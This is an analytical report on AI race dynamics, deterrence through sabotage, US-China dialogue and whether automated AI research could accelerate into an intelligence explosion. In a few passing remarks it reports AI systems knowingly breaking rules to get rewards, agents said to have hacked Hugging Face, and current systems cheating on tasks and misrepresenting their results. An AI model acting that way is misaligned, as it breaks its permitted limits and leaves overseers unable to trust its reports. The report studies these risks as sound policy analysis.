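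A race also makes safety tests less useful. Finding that a model is dangerous helps only if somebody can then delay or cancel it, and a race would make people less willing to do so. Much of current safety research consists of such tests.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives some evidence that the worry about control isn't purely theoretical. It describes AI systems that knowingly broke rules to get a reward, and cites the investigations into how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. It also reports that 40% of researchers in a 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The incidents are better evidence than the survey because they show what systems did, not what people expected. But cheating on a task takes far less capability than taking over a country.

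### A model of teams that cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a simple mathematical model to examine the temptation to sacrifice safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

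A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's skill, including its own. A laboratory could be in this position if it knew its staff and budget but not how hard the problem was. All n teams then face the same choice and pick the same level of safety, s. If one team lowers its safety a little, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams take every precaution.

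With two teams, and μ and enmity (e) both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%, because a team that expects to win only a fifth of the time has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. If e falls to 0.5, the risk drops to zero with two teams and to 60% with five.

The teams' knowledge matters too. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

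| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know their own or each other's skill. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. When everyone knows everyone's skill, the best team always wins, but it has to lower its safety far enough that the runner-up won't try to undercut it. That safety level is the leader's advantage in skill divided by the enmity, e. At an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.1 runs a 90% risk of disaster, while one ahead by 1 can be completely safe.

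This last result gives some support to Aschenbrenner's case for a long lead. But the model can't show that racing would produce such a lead, because each team's skill is set by chance and effort can't increase it. The model also leaves out attacks, theft and agreements between teams.

The model's most important assumption is that precautions slow a team down. When skill matters much more than cutting corners (a high μ), the risk falls. With two ignorant teams, the risk disappears once μ reaches 2, even at an enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues don't measure how much time precautions take in practice, so their percentages are weak evidence of the real danger. The model is more useful for showing which changes would reduce that danger, such as mergers between teams or better relations between rivals.

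### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Katzke and Futerman fear that rivals will attack a project close to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, writing with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, hopes that the same threat can keep the peace. They call this mutually assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

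As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain it, each state would be ready to disable any rival project that aimed at superintelligence. It could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strike the data centres with missiles. If every government expected this response, none would start a project that was certain to fail. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider this deterrence cheaper and more reliable than an all-out race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count it as racing because it would slow both sides down.

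But they doubt that it could do more than buy time. Destroying a data centre doesn't stop people elsewhere from developing better algorithms and chips. As these improve, developers may be able to build very advanced AI without a data centre large enough for others to see and threaten.

Sabotage may also become harder. Cyberattacks have rarely done decisive damage, even in wars between states that are good at them, and an AI project could use its own AI to find and repair its weaknesses. If cyberattacks stopped working, governments would have only missiles left for stopping a rival's project. A government that wrongly concluded its rival was training a forbidden system might then bomb the building where it thought the training was happening, and start a war.

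The threat also has to be credible to everyone. A leader who regards superintelligence as science fiction won't expect an attack and so won't hold back. Such disbelief weakens deterrence, though it also makes preventive war less likely. And because AI improves continuously, governments may disagree about when a project has gone too far, whereas the use of a nuclear weapon is unmistakable.

Deterrence might still give governments time to negotiate, but it might also make them too hostile to do so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't tell whether deterrence would carry more or less risk of nuclear war than a race would, and they leave open whether states should try it. That seems fair, since the answer depends heavily on how well future AI projects can defend themselves.

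### How belief in a race can start one

In a security dilemma, one state takes steps to defend itself, another sees those steps as a threat and responds in kind, and both end up less safe, even if neither wants a conflict. In a trust dilemma, a state prefers restraint but will race if it becomes sufficiently sure that its rival will, so a change of belief can be enough to cause a race.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry about a self-fulfilling prophecy fits this pattern. The American government may limit chip exports out of fear, and its officials may talk about dominance only to win support at home, but Chinese leaders can't see these motives. They see a rival trying to slow them down while speeding itself up, which is how Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing.

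In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum didn't think such a race had begun. Governments were putting relatively little money into the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers let anyone download their best models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that the United States has loosened its export controls several times, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed it was in a fight for survival would probably not do that.

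Nobody has shown that American talk of a race has changed Chinese policy, and China might speed up for reasons of its own. But if beliefs matter this much, reassurance could also work. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state wants its rival to lose control of its nuclear weapons, and the same should be true of superintelligence. A country that shared its safety research would make its rival's projects safer and might also look less threatening.

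### What supporters of racing can reply

A country that holds back may leave the lead to a rival that cares less about safety. Katzke and Futerman take this worry seriously and give an example. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and it considers a Chinese superintelligence equally disastrous whether or not China controls it. A government that cares only about national survival would then build one, even though it was risking the human race. The critics reply that the 20% depends partly on what China expects the United States to do, so a reliable agreement might bring it below 10%.

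Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say whether a state should hold back if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They consider such certainty unrealistic, and they are probably right. But by their own final numbers, a government should race even without certainty if it puts the chance that its rival will race above two in three, and some American officials would surely put it higher.

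If many groups can each build something dangerous, the least cautious of them decides for everyone whether it gets built. A 2020 survey counted 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed at artificial general intelligence. Few of these could afford to compete at the frontier today, so an agreement between the United States and China would cover the most important projects for now, but a smaller share of them as the cost of computing fell.

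Aschenbrenner replies that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to work on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that he doesn't explain how the leader would get that far ahead without provoking a war, or how it would then make China accept its safety rules. The leader would also have to want to slow down, and the paper finds little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is properly aligned. Hendrycks and his co-authors similarly fear that officials might accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control to avoid defeat. They compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it would correspond to an enmity above 1, a case their paper leaves out.

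The other major reply is that neither side could trust an agreement it couldn't check. Inspections may reveal too little to prove that a state is complying, or so much that they expose its other military secrets. Political scientists have found that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell the forbidden technology from civilian technology, and when the state doesn't use it throughout its economy and armed forces. Ordinary AI fits neither condition well. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would fit both, because a project to build it would need enormous and conspicuous data centres, and nobody would yet depend on a system that didn't exist. Satellites, whistleblowers, auditors and controls built into the chips could all help. They add that verification needn't be perfect when both sides gain so much from restraint.

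Katzke and Futerman are too optimistic about how easily inspectors could recognise such a project. Companies already build enormous data centres to train and run commercial models. If superintelligence comes from automated AI research, the forbidden work might take place on the same machines, and satellite images wouldn't show the difference. Inspectors would need to see what the machines were doing, and companies and armies would be reluctant to let them. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less compute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that enforcement would have to be very strong, and find few concrete proposals for it beyond severe economic sanctions. Verification would probably work best for detecting very large projects over the next few years, while the most advanced AI still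 needs so much hardware.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

The argument moved from academic papers into public politics in 2026. A letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July, and in September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators whatever its competitors did. The essay was a change of emphasis for Amodei, who had argued for a coalition strong enough to put democracies permanently ahead, although he had always wanted AI development to be safe as well.

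Sam Altman agreed with Amodei that companies needed to pace frontier AI development, and promised that OpenAI would also accept outside evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic. He cited Meta's own delay and implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports. In August he had called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes as an example of racing talk.

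President Trump rejected the call, saying that a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI. The same paper quotes his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" At the end of September, he and six large technology companies nevertheless signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The voluntary accord may make individual companies more careful, but it doesn't give any of them reason to think a competitor will slow down.

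The United States and China also began to talk. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next meeting would take place by November. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, which Trump had begun to call by that name because he disliked the usual term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the Chinese government's statement calls the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments' statements promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents.

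On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set out his hopes for the following week's meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. At the September summit, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

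These plans deal best with the danger of an accidental war. A government that can ask its rival about a strange cyberattack is less likely to assume the worst, and officials who meet regularly may learn to read each other's intentions better. But neither government has promised to limit its most advanced AI, so there is nothing yet for inspectors to verify. Shared testing methods could reduce the risk of losing control if developers use them and are willing to delay a model that fails. To escape Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, each side would also need some reason to believe that the other was holding back.

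## Whether automated AI research speeds itself up

The hope of a lasting lead and the fear of an uncontrollable race both depend largely on whether AI research would keep accelerating once AI systems did it. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips without setting off runaway acceleration. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think AI research could be different, because AI systems might eventually do nearly all the work of building their successors. The 22 writers include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies have a stake in the answer, but also academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have warned publicly about extreme risks from AI.

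Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because improving it doesn't require new chip factories. They also estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write). In one set of research tasks, models used about half a million tokens on work that would take a person a day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues say this figure could be about ten times too high or too low, and they assume that AI systems as good as top researchers would cost no more to run than today's.

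### The feedback loop as an equation

To find out whether such a workforce would keep speeding up, Chan and colleagues borrow an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, t is time, and dA/dt is how fast the quality improves. E is the effective amount of research labour, which can come from people or machines. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the speed of progress, but λ is lower if researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas are to find as the software gets better. If β is 1, each doubling of quality halves the percentage growth from the same research labour.

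Under full automation, E grows in proportion to A. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. Some improvements make the researchers smarter instead of cheaper, and Chan and colleagues assume that these also raise E in proportion, which they admit is questionable. Writing E as kA, where k is a constant, and dividing both sides by A gives

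growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant, equal to k^λ. Each doubling of software quality doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β, so the condition is that r is above 1. If r equals 1 the pace stays constant, and if r is below 1 it fades.

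*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold in terms of a reproduction number, as epidemiologists do when they ask whether each patient infects more than one other person. This framing helps to avoid the common mistake of expecting an explosion at a particular level of intelligence, because a very intelligent system could fail to start one if new ideas had become hard enough to find.

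### How progress could become ten times as fast in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. Each time software quality doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.64, but new ideas also become harder to find, which divides the pace by about 2.01. The pace therefore rises by about 31%, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last.

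They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, because software improvements currently halve the compute needed to train a model of given ability in about that time. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine, they add up the doubling times:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, AI developers would make as much progress in about five weeks as they now make in a year. The earlier illustration of a leader and a follower used the same doubling times.

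The 17 months begin once AI research is fully automated, which nobody has achieved. The calculation starts from the present pace of progress, so it leaves out any immediate jump from adding millions of automated researchers. It also leaves out shortages of compute and data. It assumes that r stays constant, although r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

A λ of 1.40 also looks too high, because it means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The economist Charles Jones, who introduced the equation in 1995, kept λ at or below 1. The averages come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), in which Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They hope the ratio r is more reliable than either exponent alone. But how quickly progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β as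 well as their ratio. The table keeps r at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, and varies only the size of the two exponents.

| λ | β | Length of each doubling | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% of the last | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% of the last | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 91% of the last | 44 months |

So even if r is right, the acceleration could take more than twice as long as Chan and colleagues calculate. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, an earlier paper by Davidson and Houlden, had a related worry that people would mistake its formal presentation for evidence. The 17-month figure is best read as an example of what one plausible value of r implies.

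### Where the estimates of r come from

If research input doubles while software quality quadruples, r is 2. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, tried to measure both in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. They measured research input by the number of published papers and took software progress from earlier estimates. Their central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9.

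The estimates are very uncertain. For language models, the 90% credible interval (the range with a 90% probability of containing the true value, if the model is right) runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values at which progress would fade. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had also concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. On these numbers, acceleration looks somewhat more likely than not, provided that nothing besides labour holds research back.

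The estimates have many weaknesses, though. Counting only papers on language models leaves out work in other fields that turned out to help. Ho and Whitfill give the example of the residual connection, a design feature of today's language models that owes much to computer vision research. They had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume steady progress. The estimates also measure how efficiently developers train models, although the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently the models run.

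Some likely errors would make estimates of r too high. Compute grew quickly during the years the data cover, and some of the apparent progress in software may have depended on that growth. The transformer, for example, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. If so, the same research effort would produce less with a fixed stock of chips.

Other errors would make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better ways of letting it use tools. They also treat better researchers as equivalent to more researchers, but a thousand mediocre scientists may be no substitute for one genius. Chan and colleagues don't claim to know which errors are larger.

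Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, based on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They estimate that its compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency improved about threefold. Compute received roughly two-thirds of the research money, so they give it two-thirds of the weight. If staff get the other third, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than software efficiency. That gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. This method ignores academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true value may be higher.

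Both methods also apply the equation far outside the conditions economists designed it for, in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. Given enough researchers, the equation predicts almost instant progress, but even an unlimited number of excellent researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

### Researchers need compute for experiments

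An automated workforce could grow much faster than the stock of chips it needs for its experiments. By one estimate, about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter. Suppose that research depends on both labour and compute, that compute has two-thirds of the weight, and that more of one can partly make up for a lack of the other. If only labour grows, r falls to a third of its previous value. The central estimates then fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between about 0.4 and 0.6, well below the threshold. The top of the interval for language models would be only 1.07.

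This reduction depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025, using changes in the relative price of researchers and compute, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In one, labour and compute were substitutes, so a company short of chips could use more researchers instead. In the other, they were strong complements, so extra researchers were of little use without extra chips.

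The versions differ in how large an experiment must be to be informative. A growing budget allows more small experiments. But if an experiment has to be almost as large as the latest training run to teach researchers anything, the number they can run grows much more slowly, because the training runs are growing too. In the version that accounts for this growth, labour and compute are complements. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion driven by software alone isn't possible if experiments must grow in proportion to training runs. More efficient software wouldn't solve this by itself, because it improves the experiments and the training runs by the same proportion.

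Nobody knows whether experiments must grow in this way. Researchers already use very small models to predict the performance of much larger ones, and automated researchers might find better ways to make these predictions. They might also design more careful experiments, or look for improvements that need hardly any testing.

Other limits on compute would slow progress less. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a rough research note that Forethought published in April 2025, examines a standard formula for combining two inputs when neither can fully replace the other. With mild dependence on compute (−0.2 on the formula's scale, where 0 is the case Ho and Whitfill used), an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. Going faster would require more chips, but even at that speed, a year's progress at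 the present pace would take less than two weeks. A compute bottleneck therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Whether one is possible depends on how much progress can accelerate before the bottleneck takes effect, and there is no good estimate of that.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe another way compute could limit progress. Better algorithms might be useful only in large training runs. In an extreme version of their model, AI systems become more capable with better software and more compute, but only until the software has improved as much as the existing chips allow. An automated laboratory might discover methods that would eventually lead to superintelligence but be unable to use them until someone built more data centres.

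### Data and tasks that AI cannot do

Language models learned much of what they know from internet text, and after 2028 the supply is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. People may also struggle to give useful demonstrations to systems that are better than they are. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly overcome these limits by having models attempt problems and learn from whether the answers are right. The same method may suit AI research, because an AI system can change a training program and measure the result. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment.

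Some researchers think that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Even if they are right, automated AI research might still speed itself up, since AI systems can filter data and write new practice problems. But some of these gains, such as the gain from removing the worst text from the training data, are available only once.

AI may also automate only part of the work. Amdahl's law applies to the parts of an AI system as well as to the tasks of its researchers. Suppose a company divides its compute equally between two processes, and automated researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce that process's compute use to zero, the company's total compute use only halves. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress speeds up for a while and then stalls. They expect AI to help most where it is easy to check whether a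 change worked, such as in making an existing model run faster. It is harder to check whether a new model design is a good choice.

Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* adds that each further task costs more to solve than the last. It predicts that AI will become reliable at many things it now does only occasionally, rather than brilliant enough in a narrow field to transform that field. Such AI would be very useful to researchers but would probably not be able to replace them.

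These objections are weaker if automation keeps spreading. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that tasks nobody has automated yet need not prevent explosive growth if AI takes them over fast enough. In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Their model includes hardware research and the reinvestment of economic output, so it doesn't directly support the claim that software alone could drive an explosion. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate.

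### The time between rounds of improvement

A company may need three months or more to train a new model, however quickly its researchers think. In the 17-month estimate, the last doubling of software quality takes about two weeks. To keep to that schedule, the company would have to get several doublings from each training run, make the runs much shorter, or improve models without retraining them from scratch. Developers already do the last of these to some extent, by giving models further training or better tools, but no one knows how much improvement this can produce.

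Equations like the one Chan and colleagues use treat improvement as continuous, and for any r above 1 they predict infinite progress within a finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that this can't happen if there is a lower limit on the "generation time", which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to a better one that can start work on the next. Only a finite number of generations then fit into any finite period, and each adds only a finite improvement.

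The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the chips they run on. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, and after four years their speed is infinite. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the doublings stop getting shorter at that point, and speed grows at a steady rate of sixteenfold a year.

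Ord thinks a lower limit is very likely. Some loops take only seconds, as when an AI system rewrites the program that manages its work, but he expects the gains from these to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. Other loops take months or, for new chipmaking technology, decades. He thinks progress could plausibly accelerate as machines replace people, then continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off.

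Ord's result doesn't refute the people who use the continuous equations, since few of them believe in infinite progress. But it means the acceleration could end well before AI approached the limits of intelligence. A limit on generation time doesn't make AI progress safe, however. If automation only multiplied the pace by ten and then acceleration stopped, the world would still get a decade of progress every year, and a leader's edge would still grow.

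Ord also points out that when A stands for efficiency, these equations describe a growing supply of labour rather than a growing intelligence. He regards this as a kind of lower bound, because AI systems could also choose to make themselves smarter. A true model of an intelligence explosion would have to include how much research a smarter system can do, which nobody has measured.

### What the laboratories report

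Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's work has changed. In its early years, people wrote all the code, and from 2023 they copied short pieces from chatbots. More recently, AI agents have begun to write and edit whole files. OpenAI told METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, that it uses AI in nearly every part of the company. The table gives the main figures on AI research from Chan and colleagues and from Cunningham and colleagues.

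| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AI's share of approved code at Anthropic | From a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August 2026 |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
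| How often Claude made a better research decision than a human researcher | 50% for models released in 2025, 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used for running internal coding agents | 100 times as large in July 2026 as six months before |
| Speed-up that Anthropic staff attributed to Claude | About fourfold |
| Speed-up that technical workers reported to METR | 1.4 to 2 times |

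All these figures point the same way, but none directly measures how much faster AI itself is improving. An engineer who merges eight times as many lines isn't necessarily making eight times as much progress, because the extra code may be less important or longer than it needs to be. If AI completes a quarter of the work, that may well be the easiest quarter. OpenAI's hundredfold increase is hard to interpret without knowing how small the initial share was.

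People also judge their own productivity badly. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speed-up at Anthropic is very likely an overestimate. They also mention a 2025 METR study, which found that AI made experienced programmers slower. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that result may no longer hold, but it is a good reason to prefer measured output to people's impressions.

Tests of what AI can do alone give mixed results. In 2023, AI systems could complete only research tasks that take experts seconds, but the best systems now complete tasks that take hours or days. They generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on a problem with a clear score, such as making a program run faster. One automated system came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, although workshops sometimes have lower standards than the main conference.

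AI systems do worse when it is unclear what has gone wrong. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra studied four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses both in choosing ideas and in carrying them out. Other researchers have found that experts rate AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, but a good proposal still has to be carried out. Current systems also cheat on tasks and misrepresent their results, so people have to spend time checking their work.

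This is strong evidence that AI now does much of the coding and a growing part of the research at these companies, but much weaker evidence that AI research has begun to speed itself up. A company could automate most of its routine work and still improve its models at the usual pace, particularly if ideas were also getting harder to find.

### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and researchers supported by METR, have roughly estimated how strong the loop is now. They ask whether AI could accelerate its own progress if people, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. A software-driven intelligence explosion requires such an acceleration, but the acceleration might be too slow or too brief to count as an explosion.

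They multiply three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the result is above 1:

- how much software progress results from a given increase in research effort;
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when software improves.

They set the return to research effort at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score, and estimate that a 1% improvement in software efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points, or 6.5 in their units. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make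 Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The measured effect seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. If AI now makes the company's engineers four times as productive, their productivity has risen by about 9% per point. If the speed-up is only twofold, the top of the range in METR's survey, the gain is about 4% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have required roughly a tenfold speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

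This conclusion is less secure than it looks. They also list an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. If that is right and research inputs still grew only threefold, the return to research effort is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The 9% implied by Anthropic's survey would then exceed the threshold, but the 4% would not. But research inputs may have grown faster recently, because companies now use much more compute to run AI researchers, which would raise the threshold again.

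Although the average doesn't show it, Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, because newer models help with much more of the work than early ones did. Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's team write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because the evidence for each bottleneck isn't overwhelming.

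If automated AI research does speed itself up, progress may accelerate only in some fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. They think the narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate first, in coding, mathematics and other work that computers can check.

### What companies could measure

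Better estimates are possible, but companies hold much of the information needed to make them. Outsiders have had little reliable data since 2024 on how much compute developers use to train their models, so they can't tell how much of the recent progress is due to software. They also know almost nothing about how research spending is split between salaries, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish these figures, along with the share of technical advances that AI produced.

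Experiments could show to what extent compute limits research. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving teams different compute budgets at random and comparing the improvements they find. Researchers could also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Both experiments would be expensive, and only a few companies have enough chips to test anything at the largest scale. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be opinions, though they would come from people who make these choices every day.

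A company could measure how better AI affects research by giving some teams a new model, leaving others with the old one, and comparing their results. That would directly test whether one more point on the index is worth 15%. Ord would add generation time to the list, and suggests that governments could require companies to report it, especially for their main training runs. If it were falling quickly, outsiders would have more reason to expect a rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on all these matters, because voluntary ones are incomplete and hard to compare.

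Even good measurements could not show how far an acceleration would go. Ord proves that returns over a limited period can't show whether growth will eventually become infinite, because weak returns can later strengthen and strong ones can fade. If r is close to 1, a small measurement error could also make a slowdown look like an acceleration, or the reverse. Repeated measurements would be more useful than a single one because they could show whether the loop was getting stronger and give some warning if it approached the threshold.

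## Whether a lead can be kept and turned into power

If AI research speeds itself up, the leader still has to stay ahead long enough to do something its rivals can't undo. Researchers have measured how far behind the followers are today, though only for released models. Judging what a lead would achieve against a nuclear-armed rival is much harder, because no country has ever disarmed one by force.

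### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models now come mainly from Chinese companies, so the comparison also gives a rough idea of how far China trails the United States.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, which is at the low end of what its data support. For each day in that period, it took the open model with the highest score on its capabilities index and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. If the open model must instead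 have the higher score, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points. Epoch AI also found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months.

Some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, but this hardly changes the estimate. Alibaba released the closed model Qwen3.7-Max in May 2026, and Epoch AI gives it a score of about 153, a score that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached six months earlier.

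The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has fewer tests of this kind, and nobody was defending the simulated networks.

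The table adds other estimates, two of them from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The comparison by country is also an Epoch finding, but this report takes it from a Hacker News headline, *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*.

| What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|
| General ability, open and closed models, 2023 to October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| General ability, open and closed models, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
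| Hacking, open models from January to September 2025 (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, open models from 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | about 7 months |
| Chinese and American models since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average |

These lags have no clear trend. The lag in general ability has grown slightly. The lag in hacking shrank in AISI's tests, but Epoch's newer figure is at the top of AISI's range.

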